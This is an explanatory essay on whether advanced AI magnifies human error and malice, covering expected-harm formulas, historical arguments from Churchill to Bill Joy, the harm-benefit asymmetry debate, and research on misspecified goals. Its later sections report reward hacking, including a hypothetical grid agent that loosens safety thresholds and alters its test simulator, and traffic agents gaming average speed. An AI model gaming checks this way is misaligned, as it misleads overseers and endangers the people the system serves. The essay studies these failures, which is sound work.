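# Whether Advanced AI Magnifies Human Error and Malice and Raises the Stakes of Action

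## What it means for a technology to amplify error and malice

A technology amplifies human error and malice when it increases the harm that a given mistake or malicious intention causes. Suppose a hospital clerk misplaces a decimal point while copying a drug dose into a paper ledger. One patient gets the wrong dose, and the nurse at the bedside may well notice. Now suppose an engineer makes the same mistake in dosing software that runs in every hospital in the country. The engineer is no more careless than the clerk, but every patient on that drug gets the wrong dose until somebody finds the fault. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may amplify error and malice more than any earlier tool, since one system can serve millions of people at once and can supply skills that its users lack. The argument that it will do so, and that people should therefore handle it with more care, extends a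 line of thought that is about a century old.

Technology amplifies good intentions too. An essay in The Conversation, part of a series by philosophers, describes technology as a means of doing great or horrible things, both quickly and at scale. The *stakes* of an action cover both possibilities, since they are the difference between the best and worst outcomes it can bring about. *Expected harm* is the sum of the harm of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability. For example, a one-in-a-hundred chance of fifty deaths, with no deaths otherwise, is an expected harm of half a death. *Designer error* is an unintentionally harmful mistake by the people who build, train or deploy a system. *Malicious use* is the use of a system by a person or group who intends harm. *Uplift* is what a user can do with an AI system beyond what the same user could do with other available tools, so it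 excludes anything a chemist could already do with a textbook and a search engine.

Error and malice in this sense belong to people. A separate worry is that an AI system might pursue aims of its own against the wishes of those who run it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats that possibility as one pathway to catastrophe, and harmful human use, organisational failure and competitive deployment as separate ones. It points out that misuse may begin with a system that works exactly as its makers intended, and can do severe harm even when the system has little autonomy. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, drew the same distinction by supposing that AI systems do what humans want and asking what there was still to fear. His answer included destruction by humans. The two categories overlap when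 designers give a system the wrong goal and it pursues that goal in ways nobody wanted, because the harm then begins with a human mistake and runs through the machine's behaviour.

### Two formulas

A rough account of malice needs four quantities:

harm from malice = people able to act × share who try × chance of success × harm per success

Suppose 1,000 people could carry out a certain fraud, one in a hundred tries it each year, a tenth of the attempts succeed, and each success costs a million dollars. That makes ten attempts, one success and an expected loss of a million dollars a year. Doubling any one factor doubles the loss, and doubling all four multiplies it by sixteen, so a technology that helps attackers a little at every stage can increase the loss more than one that helps them a lot at a single stage.

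In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) apply a similar formula to nine kinds of cyberattack. Their factors are the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage when it does. Following the procedure in a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), they estimated each factor for attackers with little or no AI and again for attackers with AI of a given measured ability, then combined the estimates by simulation. The AI of the time raised the estimated total risk in seven of the nine scenarios, and all four factors contributed to the rise. The inputs are judgements. Nine human experts provided them for one scenario, and language models in the role of experts provided them for estimates at larger scale. Murray and colleagues advise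 against basing decisions on the exact numbers, but splitting the risk up this way can help two people who disagree about the total find out which factor they disagree about.

Multiplying the number of people able to cause harm by the share who would try can mislead if ability and motive are correlated. Amodei suggests that the correlation may be negative, since someone able to release a plague today probably has a doctorate, a stable temperament, a promising career and a great deal to lose. If AI gives many more people that ability, the share who try may differ from the share among specialists. In an invented example with 1,000 specialists, of whom one in a million would try, the expected number of attackers is 0.001. If ten million more people gain the ability, the specialists' rate would give 10 attackers among them, but a rate of one in a hundred thousand would give 100.

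For error, three quantities are enough:

harm from error = number of actions × error rate × harm done before correction

The harm an error does before it is corrected usually depends on time. If the error does steady damage, the total is the damage per day multiplied by the number of days until someone fixes it. A clerk's slip might give one patient the wrong dose of a drug, but if an engineer makes the same mistake in software used by a thousand hospitals, each treating ten patients a day with that drug, and the repair takes five days, the result is 50,000 wrong doses.

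A technology that reduces errors can still increase total harm if it amplifies the harm from each one. Suppose an organisation makes 10,000 decisions a year and its staff get one in every 1,000 wrong. If each error does one unit of harm, that is ten errors and ten units of harm a year. The organisation then buys a system that errs only once in 10,000 decisions, but each error does 100 units of harm before anyone corrects it. The organisation can now expect one error and 100 units of harm a year. A manager who counted only errors would report a large improvement, even though expected harm had risen tenfold.

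The same arithmetic shows that a clean record gives little reassurance. If the error rate falls to one in a million and the harm per error rises to 10,000 units, expected harm is still 100 units a year. But errors now occur about once a century on average, and a given century has roughly a 37 percent chance of containing none.

Stakes can also rise while expected harm stays the same. An action might normally bring a benefit of 10 units but carry a one-in-1,000 chance of a loss of 1 unit instead. The stakes, measured as the gap between the best and worst outcomes, are 11, and the expected harm is 0.001. If a new tool makes the possible loss a hundred times larger and a hundred times less likely, the stakes rise to 110 but the expected harm is still 0.001. Stakes also rise if only the best outcome improves, which nobody would call a danger. Showing that AI raises the stakes of what people do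 therefore doesn't establish that it raises expected harm, which also depends on the probabilities.

### The argument in four steps

With these terms in hand, the argument runs as follows.

1. AI increases what a single action can bring about.
2. Human error and malice do not shrink in proportion.
3. Large harms are easier to cause, or harder to undo, than large benefits.
4. Therefore the danger grows, and the people who build and use AI owe more care than they did before.

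The first two premises already imply that expected harm will rise. If the harm per mistake grows faster than mistakes become rare, total expected harm increases, and the same holds for attacks. The claim about the ease of harming counters the objection that benefits will grow at the same pace and cover the losses. The conclusion also requires a moral principle that is missing from the premises, that people who can do more damage must take more care. Hardly anyone would dispute this for a cyclist who starts driving a lorry, but the principle doesn't specify how much care is needed or what kind. Writers who accept every premise have proposed measures as different as giving up whole fields of research and passing transparency laws.

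The claim that AI extends what an action can do is the least disputed of the premises. Disagreement about it is mostly about degree. In Murray and colleagues, for example, seven of the nine scenarios showed the increase and two did not.

The claim that error and malice fail to shrink in proportion is far more open to dispute. Better tools also help catch mistakes, police and security teams use them too, and institutions learn. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that more capable AI does not necessarily mean greater danger. They compare what AI systems can do with the capacity of developers, governments and other institutions to evaluate, monitor and interrupt them, and observe that safeguards may remain adequate even as the gap between the two widens. A gap that has not changed for years may also have been unsafe all along. The dispute is hard to settle largely because there is no agreed unit for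 measuring either AI capability or institutions' capacity to oversee it.

The best objection to his own position, according to Amodei, is that violent people may never use the help a model could give them. Most of them lack the patience for a project that takes months, a biological weapon may well infect whoever releases it, and it does not suit the military fantasies that many of them have. Amodei himself would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible. He replies, however, that motives change, that ideological terrorists do have patience, and that even a very rare motive has to appear only once. This reply has great force where a single success could kill millions, but very little where one costs a company a week's revenue, because the risk there depends on how often people try.

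People also disagree about whether harm is easier to cause than benefit, and the answer may differ by field. Amodei thinks defence has some hope of keeping up with attack in computer security, but much less in biology.

### The idea before AI

Churchill's *Shall we all commit suicide?* (1924) is an early and vivid statement of the premise about malice. Churchill wrote that Stone Age people were ferocious enough to wipe each other out, but they had only a "clumsy club", and their victims were few, well hidden and quick to run. Later armies had steel and roads, but hunger, mutiny and bad organisation held them back. Industrial states removed those checks. Humanity, he wrote, now had the means of its own extermination "without having improved appreciably in virtue or enjoying wiser guidance". He also argued that with the new weapons, power no longer depended on merit. Conquest had once taken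 courage and discipline, but a ruthless nation could now subdue a better one because it happened to possess some new process.

The essay was propaganda in a good cause. *Churchill and the League of Nations* (Freeman, 2010) recounts that League officials reprinted it as a pamphlet in the United States and distributed more than 250,000 copies within two weeks. Churchill returned to the theme in *Fifty Years Hence*, which is online with the earlier essay (Distributed Proofreaders Canada, 2023), and where he feared dangers out of all proportion to the growth of human intellect, character and institutions. He was thinking of governments at war and said little about accidents or lone individuals. The extermination he feared has not happened in the century since, which is some evidence against his pessimism. But even if the chance of catastrophe were 1 percent each year, there would be a better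 than one-in-three chance of a century without one.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, addressed accidents in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He accepted that people can in principle understand and criticise any machine they build, but argued that the criticism may come too late. A driver may hit a wall in the time it takes to see it and brake. In his example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, the owner may go bankrupt with a large stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. In the error formula, a faster machine does more harm before correction even if its error rate stays the same. An off switch is not enough, because an operator who lacks timely information will not know when to press it. Wiener compared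 this to ataxia, a nervous disease in which the muscles work but the patient falls over because the brain gets no signals about where the limbs are. He also warned that the purpose put into such a machine should be the one its owners really want.

The philosopher Hans Jonas drew out the consequence for ethics in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979. He had already set out the core of the argument in *Technology and Responsibility* (Jonas, 1973), where he observed that older moral codes assumed an action's effects stayed close to it in space and time. A decent person with ordinary knowledge could see most of what an act would do, and nobody blamed him for remote results he could not foresee. Nature seemed too large to damage. Jonas argued that modern technology produces effects that are vast, cumulative and often irreversible, so past experience is a poor guide for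 each new generation. He concluded that knowledge must match the causal scale of action but cannot, because the ability to predict lags behind the ability to act. On Churchill's account, better people would be safer with the same weapons. Jonas makes the stronger claim that good will alone does not remove the danger.

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Bill Joy (2000), co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would create new kinds of "accidents and abuses" and put both within reach of individuals and small groups. Nuclear weapons had needed rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons had tended to need large programmes. Joy thought the new technologies would need only knowledge, and he coined the phrase "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" to describe this. He thought self-replication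 made them more dangerous still, because a bomb goes off only once, while a replicating organism or machine can keep multiplying after a single release. Wider access raises the number of people able to act on malice, and self-replication raises the harm each success can do. Self-replication also means that a laboratory accident may keep growing after everyone has noticed it. Joy concluded from a career spent trying to make software reliable that engineers tend to overestimate their ability to design.

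Joy rejected defensive shields because a nanotechnological immune system for the planet might attack the living world. He proposed instead that people stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge, which he called relinquishment. His precedent was the United States' decision to give up biological weapons unconditionally, because others could cheaply copy such weapons once they existed. Joy admitted that the precedent fits badly. Governments had built the old weapons in their own laboratories, whereas companies were developing the new technologies for sale, and inspectors would need unprecedented access to commercial secrets to verify a ban.

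John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, whose reply appears as a chapter in *The Invisible Future*, granted that Joy was no Luddite but objected that he had projected how machines would change without considering how society would. Their objection amounts to denying the premise that error and malice will not shrink. Joy also thought a breakthrough to molecular assemblers, machines that build things atom by atom, was quite likely within twenty years, but none came in that time.

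Joy's contrast between guarded materials and free knowledge has lasted better, and Amodei applies it to AI, quoting Joy at length and taking a section title from his phrase about a "surprising and terrible empowerment". Amodei makes one important correction. Joy expected knowledge alone to be enough, but a quarter of a century later, with genomes free to download and the materials much easier to get, making a biological weapon still takes an enormous amount of expertise. The barrier turned out to be practical skill, because many steps go wrong and need someone experienced to fix them. Amodei fears that an AI system could supply that skill too, guiding an untrained person through the work over weeks or months as a help desk guides a caller through a computer repair.

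## Whether harming is easier than benefiting

Since 2008, the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu have argued that large harms are easier to cause than large benefits, most fully in *Unfit for the Future*, a book on the need for what they call moral enhancement. In an article with the same title, Persson (2012) claims that it is easier for people to kill than to save life, and that technology has increased the power to harm so much that people could now permanently end worthwhile life on Earth.

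In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), Persson and Savulescu point out that most of their readers have access to a car and live in densely populated areas. Any of those readers could drive into a crowd today and kill a number of people. Very few will get the chance to save as many today, and most never will, because a rescuer, unlike the driver, has to find many people already in danger and be able to remove the danger.

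The later version of the argument, which Persson and Savulescu (2024), in *On the prospects of longtermism*, direct at optimism about the far future, runs roughly like this:

1. A working system, such as a body or an ecosystem, needs many parts to work together, and damage to one part can stop the whole.
2. Disrupting such a system is therefore much easier than keeping it going.
3. Loss of life is irreversible, and so is much bodily damage. A good life, by contrast, needs constant upkeep in the form of food, shelter and medicine.
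4. Things can go badly in many more ways than they can go well, so effects that nobody intended are more likely to be bad than good.
5. Advanced technology in the hands of huge numbers of people has effects that are hard to foresee and spread across the globe, so the accidents get larger.

A hypothetical machine illustrates how the first steps support the claim about unintended effects. It has twenty parts, all of them necessary, and each part has a dial with ten positions, only one of which works. There are 180 ways to change a single dial on a working machine, and every one of them stops it. If one dial is already wrong, only one of the 180 changes repairs the machine, while eight leave the same dial wrong and 171 put a second dial wrong. Even if three of the 180 changes to a working machine were improvements, a random change would still do damage about 98 times in 100.

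Most of what people depend on is sturdier than this machine. A person can live with one kidney, and an airliner can land on one engine. If each of the twenty parts independently fails 5 percent of the time, the machine works only about 36 percent of the time, but with a spare for every part it works about 95 percent of the time. People also seldom make changes blindly. An engineer with a test bench can try all 180 changes, discard the 177 bad ones and copy the three good ones into a million machines. Rare improvements can thus add up to large benefits, provided the failures happen where they do little damage. The machine is a better model of things that exist in one copy and have no separate place to test changes, such as the Earth's climate.

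### Chances to kill and chances to save

The bioethicist John Harris thinks the claim is plainly false. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), he cites people who saved many lives in minutes, among them Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who helped overpower a man trying to set off a bomb on a 2009 flight carrying 290 people. Persson and Savulescu answer that they never denied such rescues happen. Their claim is about how often people get the chance, and Schuringa got that chance only because someone else was trying to kill everyone on board.

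Charity is a harder case for them. They accept that most people in rich countries could relatively easily save about 1,350 lives over a lifetime by giving to the most cost-effective aid agencies. But they say donors can do this only because the world is so unequal and other people have already built the agencies, so donors cannot claim all the credit. A fair comparison would include equally efficient agencies for killing and leave out the laws and security measures that now restrain pilots, doctors and chefs.

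The point about credit is weak, because the driver also relies on things other people built, including the car and the road. Expected harm and benefit depend on what an act changes in the world as it is, where a well-off donor can do more good over a lifetime than a driver can do harm in an afternoon. The point about restraint is better, because societies put far more effort into preventing killing than into preventing giving, and that effort may be a large part of why mass killing is rare.

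Persson and Savulescu also argue that killing would do more harm than saving does good even if the two were equally easy. Their reason is that a killing is enough to take away a person's whole future, whereas a rescue is only one of countless things that future depends on. This is hard to reconcile with their own definition of benefiting people as making them better off than they would have been without the act. By that definition, a swimmer who saves a drowning child with sixty good years ahead makes as large a difference as a murderer who drowns such a child.

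Harris makes a similar point about the whole world, arguing that anyone who kills the owner of a doomsday machine just before he uses it has saved everything he was about to destroy. Persson and Savulescu reply that this rescuer has not secured the future, because another attacker or an asteroid may come tomorrow, whereas the harm from a successful attack would be permanent. They call this Ultimate Harm, an event that makes worthwhile life on this planet impossible for ever, and they argue that nobody could provide an ultimate benefit to match it. Harris had already conceded this, writing that "There is no such thing as *ensuring* safety". This part of their case looks right, because even if one rescue saves as much as an attack would have destroyed, rescuers have to succeed every time.

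The argument assumes that life is worth living. Persson and Savulescu accept that the asymmetry reverses when a life is worse than non-existence, so that ending it can be the greater benefit. This is why they think euthanasia can be a benefit.

### Motives, side effects and mistakes

The philosopher William MacAskill defends longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he observes that people sometimes do good just because it is good, but rarely do evil just because it is evil. Even the worst atrocities have mostly been a means to something else or a side effect, and sadists may partly want power or status. He infers from this asymmetry that "eutopia", the best possible future, is much more likely than "anti-eutopia", the worst.

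Persson and Savulescu accept the observation but reject the inference. People favour themselves and those close to them, and they harm others, as a means or a side effect, when pursuing small gains for that circle. A government might use nuclear or biological weapons to gain power without wanting anyone's suffering for its own sake. People also cause harm by mistake, and wishful thinking makes this more likely because those who want a project to succeed tend to underestimate its dangers.

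They add that we can learn little about the average by comparing the two extremes. Suppose the best future has a 2 percent chance and is worth 100 units, while the worst has a 0.1 percent chance and is worth minus 100. The best is twenty times as likely as the worst. But if a moderately bad future worth minus 10 has a 60 percent chance, and a moderately good one worth 10 has the remaining 37.9 percent, the expected value is slightly below zero. These numbers are invented, and different ones could give a positive result. MacAskill grants that the worst experiences are further below zero than the best are above it, which makes a positive expected value harder to reach.

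This reply is incomplete, however, because selfish people also help strangers, both as a means and as a side effect. A baker who cares only about money still feeds his customers. So even if most harm is a by-product of other aims, it doesn't follow that most by-products are harmful. To show that, Persson and Savulescu need the claim that things can go badly in more ways than they can go well. But the number of ways would settle the question only if people's actions led to good and bad outcomes more or less at random, and prices, laws and the fear of losing customers all steer people away from the bad ones.

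Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), which MacAskill later co-wrote, uses a model similar to the twenty-part machine. It treats the value of a future as the product of several factors, which might include happiness, autonomy and diversity. With five factors, each drawn at random between 0 and 1, the average factor is 0.5, but the average future is worth only about 0.03, because one low factor makes the whole product low. The essay concludes that a single flaw can remove most of a future's value, and that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best. But no future in this model is worth less than zero, so the model gives a reason to expect disappointment but little evidence about whether disaster is likely.

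### Vaccines, smallpox and fertiliser

Persson and Savulescu also write that technology has produced weapons of mass destruction but no instrument that could do a comparable amount of good, a claim that can be tested against history.

The eradication of smallpox is the obvious counterexample. Harris cites estimates that the disease killed between 300 and 500 million people in the twentieth century. In 1967, when the World Health Organization stepped up its eradication campaign, smallpox threatened 60 percent of the world's population and killed one victim in four. Ten years later, vaccinators had stopped it. The lower estimate averages 3 million deaths a year, and at that rate about 150 million more people would have died by now. That figure is crude, since ordinary vaccination would have kept reducing the toll, but the benefit is still growing.

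Persson and Savulescu reply that the smallpox campaign took ten years and had to reach every country, including the worst governed. A deliberate epidemic could kill as many people as the campaign saved, and much faster, and it takes less medical knowledge to spread a disease than to prevent one. Even if protecting people from smallpox were as easy as infecting them, a killer could choose some other means.

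Even so, the eradication of smallpox also took advantage of how easy it is to destroy things. The virus could survive only by infecting new people, and once vaccination had stopped it from spreading anywhere, little was needed to maintain the benefit beyond guarding the remaining laboratory stocks. Persson and Savulescu accept that removing something bad can do as much lasting good as removing something good does harm. But they set the point aside as irrelevant because their example is the painless extinction of all life in a hellish world. Smallpox eradication is a much more ordinary example that didn't require anyone's death.

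Synthetic fertiliser, which neither side discusses, may be an even harder case for Persson and Savulescu. Shortly before the First World War, German chemists developed the Haber-Bosch process, which makes ammonia from nitrogen in the air. The ammonia has been used in explosives as well as fertiliser. By common estimates, crops grown with fertiliser made this way feed nearly half the people now alive. Without it, some of those people would have found other food and others would never have been born, so the number of lives it has saved is uncertain. Still, it benefits billions of people, and Persson and Savulescu think weapons of mass destruction could kill billions. Their claim that no instrument does good on this scale is therefore doubtful at best, particularly since it compares what weapons could do with what other inventions have already done.

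Their case is stronger when it concerns what one person can do quickly, but Harris disputes this too. Vaccines took a long time to develop, but so did handguns, whose history goes back to ninth-century China or thirteenth-century Europe. Once both exist, Harris argues, a nurse could give polio vaccine on sugar lumps to 32 children in about the time a gunman took to kill 32 people at Virginia Tech in 2007.

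Harris is right that both tools rest on centuries of other people's work. But even against a disease as deadly as smallpox, 32 doses would save eight lives, not 32, and only if everyone in the queue would otherwise have caught it. Vaccination saves millions because health workers give millions of doses, each of which removes a small risk. Fertiliser likewise does good only as long as factories keep making it and farmers spread it every season. Building a bomb also takes thousands of people, but once it exists, a few people can cause all its harm with one decision. A parliament can vote for famine relief in a few minutes, as Harris points out, but many other people must then carry out the decision before anyone is fed.

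### Knowledge as rescue

Critics also object that the argument overlooks what people lose by holding back. In their first paper on the subject, Persson and Savulescu likened scientific progress to a lottery with a 1 percent chance of losing everything and a 2 percent chance of a small gain, which they thought it "almost crazy" to enter. Fenton replies in *The perils of failing to enhance* (2010) that the gain is small only for those who already live well, and that people who face disease, disability or crop failure stand to gain a great deal. Fenton also argues that standing still is unsafe, since humanity may need new inventions to survive climate change. Harris adds that people go on dying of preventable causes during any delay.

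Persson and Savulescu deny that they want to halt science. They originally claimed that scientific progress is worse in one respect, because it makes weapons of mass destruction easier to misuse. They have since suggested that progress became worse overall about half a century ago, when it first gave people the means to cause Ultimate Harm, and will remain so until people can handle those means responsibly. Fenton's objection still counts against using the asymmetry on its own as a reason to stop research, because abandoning a line of research may mean losing a way to save people.

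Since nobody can take the destructive power back, Persson and Savulescu conclude that people's motives have to improve. They think human moral psychology evolved for small groups with simple tools, and that moral teaching has achieved little since the time of Buddha and Socrates. They therefore want research into drugs or genetic methods that would strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. The main objection is that such methods are themselves dangerous. Agar (2013), in *Moral bioenhancement is dangerous*, argues that trying to greatly improve moral motivation by biomedical means would almost inevitably make people morally worse, because no pill is likely to improve judgement directly. Coyne (2018), in *An Unfit Future*, draws on Jonas and remains sceptical even assuming the methods would work.

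A narrower version of the claim that harming is easier than benefiting survives these objections. One person acting quickly can usually destroy more than they can save, and extinction is permanent in a way that no rescue is. Neither point shows that technology does more harm than good overall, and the record of vaccines and fertiliser suggests that so far it has done more good. But the narrower version is enough for the argument about amplified error and malice, which is mainly about cases where a single decision has great power and nobody can undo the result. There is much less reason to think that harming is easier where many people make small decisions that others can reverse.

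## Mistakes in the goals given to AI systems

An AI system's goal shapes everything the system does, so a small mistake in choosing it can cause great harm. Wiener illustrated this in 1960 with a machine that decides when to launch missiles. Nobody could train such a machine on real nuclear wars, so its designers would have to use a war game with rules for scoring a victory. He warned that if the scoring differed from what the country wanted, the machine might sacrifice the country's survival to win on points. Wiener compared this to old stories in which magic grants wishes literally. In "The Monkey's Paw", by W. W. Jacobs, a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation after factory machinery kills his son.

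AI developers now face the same problem as the designers of that war game. They train many systems by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score called a reward, and adjusts itself to earn more. What developers want, such as a helpful answer, is usually hard to measure, so they reward something easier. This is a *proxy objective*, the measurable goal that designers train a system to pursue in place of what they want. It may be a count of clicks, or it may come from a *reward model*, a second AI system that learns from people's choices between answers to predict which ones they will prefer. *Reward hacking* means earning a high proxy reward in a way that damages what the designers wanted. (Designers can also want the wrong things, which is a separate problem.)

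*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, counts a proxy as faulty whenever it ranks outcomes differently from the designers' true preferences. Early in training, high scores usually go with good work. They become a less reliable sign of it later, as the system moves towards unfamiliar kinds of output where superficial signs of quality can dominate the score.

### A goal that leaves something out

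Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved that leaving a single valued thing out of a goal can lead to unlimited harm. In their model, a person values several goods and gives a robot a proxy that counts only some of them. The result depends on four assumptions:

1. The proxy omits at least one good that the person values, and it never changes.
2. The goods compete for limited resources, so the robot can eventually increase one only by reducing another.
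3. The robot keeps optimising until the proxy score is as high as it can go.
4. The omitted good can fall very low, and past some point no gain in the other goods makes up for the loss.

If the omitted good can fall far enough, the robot will eventually push the person's total value below any given level, whatever optimisation method it uses.

Suppose a robot can divide ten units of a resource between two goods, *a* and *b*. The true value is ln *a* + ln *b*, so each extra unit of a good adds less than the one before. The proxy counts only *a*. The robot starts with two units in *a*, five in *b* and three unused.

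| Units of *a* | Units of *b* | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 2.30 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | 9.99 | −2.30 |

At first the robot uses the idle units, and the person gains. A developer who stopped watching at (5, 5) would conclude that the proxy worked. Past that point, the robot can raise its score only by taking from *b*, and the true value falls without limit as *b* approaches zero.

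The result depends heavily on the assumption about how far the omitted good can fall. If a law guaranteed at least one unit of *b*, the robot would have to stop at (9, 1), and the loss from the peak would be about 1. If the true value were *a* + *b*, moving units from one good to the other would not change the total. The theorem therefore applies to goods that people cannot do without, such as food and water, and much less to goods that can replace each other, such as two brands of coffee.

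Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also modelled a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, all of which compete for users' limited attention. When the system optimized a proxy that covered only revenue and engagement, total value rose at first and then fell. Proxies that covered any other pair of these goals also eventually led to a loss.

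One remedy is to forbid the robot from changing any good that the proxy leaves out. Listed and omitted goods then no longer compete for resources. In the ten-unit example, the robot would use up the idle units and stop at (5, 5). But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit that it is hard to keep a robot from affecting a large set of things that nobody has listed.

Employers' instructions rarely backfire by being followed too literally, because employees fill in the gaps. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, compares a faulty reward to an employment contract, which cannot cover every situation. Human workers consider what their community thinks is wrong even in situations the contract doesn't cover, and the paper argues that AI systems will have to do the same.

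Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, and newer ones can often infer such unstated limits. If a model told to maximise *a* reliably inferred that its user also cared about *b*, and acted on that, its goal would in effect include both. The theorem's assumption that the goal omits something people value would then no longer hold. But if training rewards only *a*, a model may learn to neglect *b* even when it can infer that *b* matters. The model would also have to infer everything important, since the theorem applies if the goal omits even one thing people value.

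### How small the mistake can be

A designer can also make a mistake by adding a reward for a step towards the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses proxies that reward such a step as though it were valuable in itself. For example, a robot might earn 1,000 points for each delivery of medicine, with a round trip of 10,000 steps, an average of 0.1 points per step. To encourage the robot to stock up, its designer adds one point for every step it spends at the warehouse with a full load. Although this bonus is only a thousandth of the reward for a delivery, the robot can now average a full point per step by staying at the warehouse forever, so the best policy under the proxy is never to deliver anything.

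*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines how much a designer must specify to make a goal safe when the goal scores only outcomes, however the system reaches them. In one example, an AI agent maintains the software of an electricity grid and earns rewards for avoiding outages and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It also alters the simulator so that its code still passes. These changes make a catastrophic blackout much more likely. The designer could forbid both tricks once somebody had thought of them, but there are too many others to list in advance. An agent that acted at random would be fairly harmless, because the engineers would seldom accept its changes.

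Marklund and colleagues proved a lower limit on the information that a safe goal must contain:

information needed ≥ (1 / attainability) × rarity factor

Attainability is the best chance a capable agent has of bringing about any one outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. The rarity factor grows as safe outcomes become rarer among the results of pursuing an arbitrary goal. Because most safe outcomes will turn out to be unattainable, the designer has to pick out a great many of them. Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome of the grid software might take terabytes, and that a safe goal might need millions or billions of such descriptions.

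The limit is much lower if safe outcomes are only moderately rare. Suppose the best possible result scores 1, and pursuing an arbitrary goal scores about 0.001 with little spread. Suppose also that safety requires a score of 0.5 and that attainability is one in a million. The rarity factor is then about 4 bits, and the minimum is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. A person's choice between two answers supplies at most one bit, so the designer would need at least four million choices, which is a large but possible number. A safe goal might still need far more than the minimum.

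The proof also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the others, although an extension allows for groups of similar outcomes. This assumption would be less realistic for a model that generalised well from a few human judgements.

### Faulty rewards in experiments

In 2019 OpenAI accidentally trained a language model to do the opposite of what its researchers wanted, which was to continue stories in a positive and happy way. Workers chose the best of several continuations, a reward model learned from their choices, and the language model learned to score well on the reward model. A penalty kept its text close to natural language. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that a change to the code reversed the sign of the reward, so the worst continuations scored best. This alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug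 also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the text stayed fluent. Because the workers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent.

The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only after the run had finished. They suggested a safeguard, like the cord on Toyota's production lines, that would have let any worker stop the run.

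The same project had a subtler fault in a model trained to summarise news articles, which learned to copy whole sentences 98 percent of the time. Workers still preferred its summaries to the human-written ones in 84 percent of comparisons. The researchers suspected that workers were mainly checking for copied text, because that was quick. The harm was slight, since copying at least kept the summaries truthful. The researchers judged 29 out of 30 accurate.

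Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether more capable agents exploit faulty rewards more. They deliberately wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the video game Riverraid. They trained agents of different sizes on these rewards and then scored them on the true ones. In five of the nine cases the true reward fell as the agents became larger, and in four of those five it fell suddenly at a certain size.

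In one traffic task, some cars had to merge onto a highway. The true goal included short journeys, but the faulty reward measured average speed. Small agents eased their cars into the traffic. Larger agents stopped their cars before they could merge, so that the more numerous cars already on the highway never had to slow down. Average speed rose, but so did average journey time, because the stopped cars were stuck. A developer who tested only small agents would not have seen this problem.

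The faulty reward was strongly correlated with the true one in most of the tasks, so a designer can't rely on a proxy just because it usually agrees with what people want. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect misbehaving agents by comparing their actions with a trusted agent's, but every detector performed poorly on at least one task.

The count of five failures makes the results sound worse than they are. The larger pandemic agent kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. It counted as a failure because it imposed restrictions before the public could see a need for them, which the true reward penalized as politically damaging. The larger insulin agent reduced the patient's medical risk but cost more money. Some patients and voters would prefer these results. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that research on specification errors can establish that a kind of failure exists,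 but not how probable extinction is.

### How far to push a proxy

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true score of a language model rises and then falls. Human ratings are expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, stood in for people. They called its scores the "gold" reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on most of those labels as proxies, and optimised language models against the proxies. In one method, the language model writes many answers and the proxy picks the best. The gold score then followed a simple formula:

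gold score = *d* × (α − β × *d*)

Here *d* measures how far optimisation has moved the answers away from the original model's, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The score peaks at *d* = α / 2β and returns to its starting value at *d* = α / β. If α were 1 and β were 0.1, optimisation would improve the answers until *d* reached 5. At 10 the gain would be gone, and beyond that the answers would be worse than the original model's, even though the proxy score kept rising.

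A proxy can be inaccurate without causing such a fall. Suppose its errors are random and independent of true quality, and that the errors and true quality follow bell curves of equal width. On average, true quality would then rise by one point for every two-point rise in proxy score, so optimisation would improve quality by less than the proxy score but would never do harm. Gao and colleagues did observe a fall, so their proxies' errors were not of this simple kind.

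Their results also qualify the finding that more capable agents exploit faulty rewards more. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but it did not over-optimise more, and its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. Larger reward models and more data gave better gold scores. If developers improve their proxies along with their systems, greater capability does not necessarily make this problem worse.

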